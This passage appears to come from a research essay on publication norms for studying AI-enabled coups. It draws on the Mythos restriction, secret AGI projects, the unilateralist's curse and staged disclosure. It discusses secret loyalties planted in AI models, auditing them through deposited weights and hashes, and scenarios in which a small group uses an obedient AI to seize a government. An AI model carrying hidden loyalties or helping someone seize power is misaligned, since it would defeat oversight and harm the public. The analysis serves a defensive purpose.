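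Restricting access to powerful AI may draw attention away from fixing vulnerable computer systems. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but that governments should put more effort into making computer systems hard to attack. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Patching also matters for preventing coups, because a patched system is harder to attack for plotters in government and AI companies as well as for foreign criminals.

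Glasswing followed Forethought's advice to give hacking ability first to those who protect critical systems. But Anthropic kept control of the model while letting its partners use it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch Mythos 5 off for everyone. None of the eleven named partners was a legislature or a court, which would need such help most in a constitutional crisis.

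### Why secrecy adds to the danger

Outsiders could argue about Mythos because Anthropic had announced it. If a company hides its best model, outsiders can't ask for access or object to how the company uses it. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that the gap could widen, because companies have a strong reason to keep AI private if it speeds up their own research.

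In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for months, to avoid a public backlash and to stop competitors from speeding up. They would probably tell the president, though. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

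In Kokotajlo's scenario, only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group from the company and the White House would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If the AI turned out obedient, that group could use it to take over the government. Its members might be tempted even if they started with good intentions, for example because they feared being tried for reckless decisions they had made.

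The secrecy might not even work against foreign rivals. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding. They also tried to hide it from the Soviet Union, but Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger because it would make rivals race harder, but now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway. The newer view may be too strong, since OpenAI's rush to work on the Navier–Stokes equations suggests that news of a rival's progress can still change what a company does. Kokotajlo's case is stronger on coups, because people cannot resist a plan they don't know about.

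Companies can be less secretive about their models without releasing the weights. Kokotajlo wants them to publish how well their internal models perform and why they believe those models are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers could use the models under heavy monitoring, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. The companies would keep the weights private, so terrorists could not run the models without supervision.

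One reader objected that publicity would not change who holds power, because the developers would still choose the AI's aims, and the government could take over if they tried to let the public choose. Kokotajlo accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions. But legislators, judges and competitors would see those decisions, and as long as they still had some power of their own, their ability to organise against the decision-makers would be a real constraint.

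### When does sharing lower both risks?

Sharing access with several parties prevents coups only if they can stop one another. In the following example, which uses invented figures, each party with access has a 2 per cent chance of trying to seize power. If no other party has access, the attempt always succeeds. If others do, each has an independent 70 per cent (strong checks) or 20 per cent (weak checks) chance of stopping it. Each party with access also has a 0.2 per cent chance of letting the system leak.

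| Parties with access | Coup risk, strong checks | Coup risk, weak checks | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 2.7% | 2% |

With strong checks, sharing among four parties cuts the risk of a coup to about 0.2 per cent (4 × 2% × 0.3³), and adding six more parties mostly increases the risk of leaks. With weak checks, sharing among four doubles the risk of a coup, because there are more potential plotters and little to stop them. Four parties are safer than one only if each has more than a 37 per cent chance of stopping another.

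Sharing access to powerful AI among bodies that all answer to the president does little to stop a self-coup, and the same is true of sharing military commands. Sharing access with opposition legislators, courts and independent auditors helps more, provided they have staff who can operate the system and records of how everyone else uses it. No other party should be able to cut off their access alone, because a plotter would start by doing so.

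Giving more parties access makes a leak more likely, but a leak does less harm if those parties have already fixed the weaknesses a thief would exploit. Suppose that when only one party has access, the chance of a leak is 0.2 per cent and half of leaks lead to a serious attack. The risk of an attack is then 0.1 per cent. If four parties have access, a leak is four times as likely, but if their repairs mean that only one leak in ten leads to a serious attack, the risk falls to 0.08 per cent, and sharing has reduced both dangers.

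Few organisations can both fix vulnerable software and help prevent a coup. An electricity company can patch its own software but cannot stop a president from seizing power. A parliamentary committee might be able to, but it doesn't maintain a power grid. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members for their ability to make repairs, so a similar group meant to guard against coups would need different members.

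Some AI abilities create threats that can't be fixed with anything like a software patch. If an AI system can design a new weapon, giving four organisations their own copies of the system creates four places from which the design could leak, and none of those organisations could repair the world's defences against the weapon in a few weeks. It would be safer to keep one well-guarded copy and require several independent bodies to approve each use.

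## How can researchers lower the risks, and at what cost?

Researchers who study AI-enabled coups mostly decide for themselves how much to publish, how to phrase it and who sees it first. More experienced colleagues advise them to be careful with these decisions, but too much caution can keep a useful warning from the people who would act on it.

### Less detail

In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that nobody should publish a detailed, novel handbook for staging a coup with AI. For other public work, Hadshar recommends keeping it abstract and asking which particular people would learn something from it. This is more useful than asking whether a text is dangerous in general, because some readers may already know what it says.

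The 80,000 Hours profile favours work on safeguards over detailed threat modelling. It also suggests that people should probably work on something else if they lack good judgement about backfire risks or have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback.

Davidson wants more detailed threat modelling, because working through a threat in detail suggests safeguards against it. On AXRP he gave an example that came from considering how a company might hide a secret loyalty. Each company could deposit a copy of its models' weights somewhere secure. Auditors could then test the copy years later with better tools, even if an executive had deleted the original to destroy the evidence.

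Hadshar and Davidson disagree less than they seem to, because researchers can model a threat in detail without publishing the details. For example, a legislator can understand why AI companies should deposit their model weights without reading a plan for planting a secret loyalty in a model.

But warnings that leave out detail persuade fewer people. The table covers two versions of the invented article from the break-even test, the original and the more revealing one that added ten times as much risk. Making either version more abstract is assumed to cut its effect on reform by 60 per cent.

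| Version of the article | Risk added (points) | Risk removed (points) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 lower |
| General, made more abstract | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 lower |
| Revealing | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 higher |
| Revealing, made more abstract | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 lower |

Cutting detail makes the revealing article slightly beneficial instead of clearly harmful, but it removes more than half of the general article's potential benefit. Hadshar's advice therefore suits work that would teach a capable reader something. Applying it to everything would mostly make harmless articles less useful.

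### Duller words

Hadshar, who told 80,000 Hours that "boring is good", took coups out of the profile's title partly to avoid political fights. The new title also reflects a change of subject, because Hadshar had come to care more about other routes to concentrated power, such as extreme wealth and the public's declining ability to understand events.

Davidson thinks talking explicitly about coups helps researchers think clearly, but sounds extreme to many other people and seems to accuse individuals. He prefers to discuss secret loyalties using the term "system integrity", meaning that an AI system does what its makers say it does and nobody has tampered with it. He suggests discussing self-coups in terms of checks and balances or the rule of law.

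In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that raising awareness is plainly good for some causes but not for this one, because the subject could become polarised. He advised people speaking in public not to point at individuals, and said they can often argue for a safeguard without mentioning a seizure of power. For instance, they could argue for monitoring how a company's staff use its models on the grounds that it would help to catch foreign spies.

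Leaving out the main reason for a safeguard could distort it. If legislators pass a monitoring rule to catch spies, they may apply it strictly to junior engineers and exempt the chief executive, who is better placed to plant a secret loyalty. Legislators who had never heard of secret loyalties would see no problem with the exemption. Opponents might also feel deceived if they later discovered the advocates' main reason. Advocates can avoid both problems by leading with the ordinary reasons and then stating that the rule has to cover the people at the top, whoever they are.

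Hadshar and Davidson rely on their own judgement about how readers will react. A survey could test that judgement cheaply by describing the same safeguard in different words to supporters of different parties.

### Why the most optimistic group decides

When several authors could publish the same thing, they can produce a bad result together even if each is careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one member of a group can act for everyone. All the members want what is best, but they misjudge it in different ways, and the one who most overestimates the benefits goes ahead. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

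If *N* groups each have an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful text to be safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). With five groups it is 41 per cent, and with thirty it is 96 per cent. This risk will therefore grow as funders such as Longview Philanthropy bring more people into the field. This supports the 80,000 Hours advice that most people should not work on the subject directly, but a smaller field also has fewer people to notice mistakes.

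The formula overestimates the danger if the groups make the same mistakes. People who study AI-enabled coups often share funders and friends, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If all ten groups always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would be only 10 per cent.

A group can correct for the curse without consulting anyone by asking whether the text would still seem worth publishing if every other group that had considered it had decided against. In one version of the model, if only one group could publish, it should do so whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. If two groups could publish, each should do so only when the benefits seem to exceed the harms by about half a standard deviation of the error in its estimates. With four groups, the margin rises to one standard deviation.

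Groups that can talk to each other could agree not to publish until others also judge the text safe. In the example with ten groups, requiring a second group to judge the text safe cuts the chance of wrongful publication from 65 to 26 per cent, and requiring a third cuts it to 7 per cent. But giving every group a veto would risk blocking valuable texts. If each of the ten groups had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a valuable text to be dangerous, and any one could stop it, they would block it 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this problem to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

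Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support their advice to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought that a leak would do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues point out, however, that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. One who failed was Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a rabbit plague.

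Any norm against publishing unilaterally should exempt whistleblowers. A researcher who describes how a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system might give an executive the idea, but an engineer who reveals that an executive is already doing it tells that executive nothing new and warns everyone else.

### Review before release

The simplest remedy is to get a second opinion. If each of the ten groups asked a reviewer who was wrong as often as the group was, but independently, both would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one group published the harmful text would fall to just under 10 per cent. If the reviewers repeated half of the groups' mistakes, that chance would still be 40 per cent. A close colleague is therefore a poor choice, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Work that combines computer science with politics needs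 a reviewer from each field, because an engineer may not realise that a passage about military loyalties is new.

Scientific journals have tried something similar. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help with biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on those papers. Though not legally binding, the agreement made it harder for one optimistic editor to decide for everyone. A similar agreement would do less for research on AI-enabled coups, because much of it appears on the websites of the organisations that produce it.

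Sending a draft out for review also makes a leak more likely. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who disagree about whether to share information may be unable to settle the disagreement by sharing it. If each reader has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a draft, the risk of a leak is about 6 per cent with three readers and about 33 per cent with twenty. It makes sense to start with two or three reviewers, and perhaps to send them a summary instead of the full draft.

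Researchers could share their work in stages, first with people able to fix the weakness it describes and later with the public. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* objects that Anthropic's staged release of Mythos lets a few private actors choose who can prepare, and the same objection would apply here. The official who could close a loophole may also be the person most likely to exploit it. Researchers would reduce that danger by sending the work on the same day to several bodies that do not answer to one another, such as both parties' staff on a legislative committee and an independent auditor.

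Researchers who delay publication while a weakness is fixed should set a publication date at the start, so that the delay does not become permanent. Security researchers often do this when they report a flaw to a software maker. If nobody has fixed the weakness by that date, the researchers can publish the case for a safeguard and leave out the details most useful to someone who would exploit the weakness.

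### Written rules and informal help

Longview Philanthropy's written rule on publication applies only to companies that Longview funds. These companies must publish their reports, data and software free of charge within a reasonable time, and before using the results themselves. The rule makes an exception for "legitimate national/public security concerns" but leaves open who decides what counts. It seems to exist mainly to stop companies from profiting from charitable money, so it is weak evidence of how Longview weighs openness against the risk of spreading dangerous ideas.

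Longview also sets conditions that address backfire more directly. It will not fund partisan proposals or attempts to influence elections. It warns applicants who want to build tools against secret loyalties that a state could misuse the same tools to control how companies train their models.

The Future of Life Institute has backed a project to map the most likely scenarios for AI-enabled power concentration and identify specific weaknesses in how countries are governed. Legislators need a list like this to know what to fix, but by the logic of Bostrom's typology, it would also help a plotter find those weaknesses. How much it helps each of them depends largely on which parts the researchers publish.

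Newcomers can also ask for help. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed to applications in February 2026, offered some people calls with its own experts and introductions to others. Asking for help could catch many mistakes, but only if newcomers realise they have a question. A short written policy would be more reliable. It could name who reviews sensitive work and who decides when reviewers disagree, and set a date for reconsidering anything withheld.

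### What secrecy costs

Davidson's idea about depositing weights improved within minutes of his describing it in public. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that a company could deposit one model and run another. Davidson suggested comparing hashes, short codes computed from the weights that would reveal any difference. Filan then proposed chips that check which weights they are running. Davidson called this a great idea and said he hadn't thought of it.

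Filan also found a problem with law-following AI. AI systems that always enforced the law might prevent changes like the illegal breakaway of the British colonies that formed the United States. Davidson had assumed that a nuanced version would leave enough flexibility, but conceded that in practice it might lock in too much. He could have shown Filan a private draft, but authors can't know in advance everyone who will have a useful objection.

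Secrecy also withholds information from the people who are supposed to prevent coups and entrenchment. Legislators are unlikely to demand a safeguard against a danger they have never heard of, and they have good reason to doubt a researcher who says the most convincing evidence is too sensitive to show them. A closed briefing can inform a few legislators, but not the soldiers and officials who would have to recognise an illegal order, or the voters whose support a law may need. Longview wants the public to be well informed as a check on powerful institutions.

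Needless caution can also damage a field's reputation. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the worry about releasing GPT-2 was misguided, and that people working on AI safety had not been sympathetic enough to supporters of open-source AI. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, replied that it was at least worth asking whether each new model was dangerous. Davidson would release a model by default, but go very slowly once there was even a small risk of an irreversible catastrophe.

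A permanent dictatorship would be irreversible, but most articles barely affect its likelihood. Davidson's standard would justify not publishing a new method of hiding secret loyalties from auditors, but it would be hard to use against an essay on a president's emergency powers. Delaying publication could also contribute to a catastrophe if a safeguard came too late as a result.

Hadshar believes that this work does not suit researchers who need to be able to say whatever they think is true, and acknowledges this as another drawback. Without them, the field may avoid some reckless publications, but it will probably also lose some of its most persistent critics.

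### Caution can look like a bid for power

An outsider could reasonably be alarmed by the small network of people who do this research, even though their motives may be excellent. They privately discuss how a small group could take over a country. They also decide what the public may know, raise money from rich donors, and try to place sympathetic people in governments and AI companies.

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), by Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, describes the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its own power, whatever its members intend. Ngo's examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring people who already worry about AI when hiring and awarding grants, and keeping research from the public. Ngo accepts that anyone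 who wants to get things done has to seek some power, but thinks AI safety groups do so more than most other advocates, partly because of their sense of urgency.

Outsiders cannot check motives, so they often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo argues that this is a sensible defence, because people often invent good reasons for taking power. This habit also leads people to resist safety groups even when the groups' arguments are sound. Ngo points to public criticism of unreleased models and billionaire donors, and to the rise of a movement for rapid, open-source AI development. As control of AI becomes more valuable, more people very good at winning power struggles will compete for it, and safety groups will find it harder to get their way by seeking influence.

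Ngo expects work that informs the public or creates mechanisms to keep power from becoming too concentrated to attract much less suspicion. Research on AI-enabled coups should therefore be among the easiest parts of AI safety to defend, but only if outsiders can see it. Ngo also warns against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome. People who believe this try to control others, which provokes a backlash, and the backlash makes them more worried and leads them to try to take more control.

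The post shows that AI safety groups have met resistance, but not how much of it was caused by their pursuit of influence. Companies and developers who benefit from open models had their own reasons to oppose restrictions. One reader later reviewed the post, scored it zero, and argued that any prominent AI safety issue in the United States will become polarised unless the electoral system changes, and that Ngo had underestimated how hard this is to avoid. If so, tactful wording can only delay polarisation. Advocates would do best to use the delay to win votes from both parties for specific safeguards, before most voters have heard of the subject. But opponents might see a law passed so quietly as the work of insiders.

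Researchers can make some secrecy less suspicious by announcing that they have withheld part of a study, explaining in general terms why, and naming the people who reviewed the decision. A reviewer such as a civil liberties lawyer who distrusts AI safety groups would reassure the public more than another researcher with the same funder.
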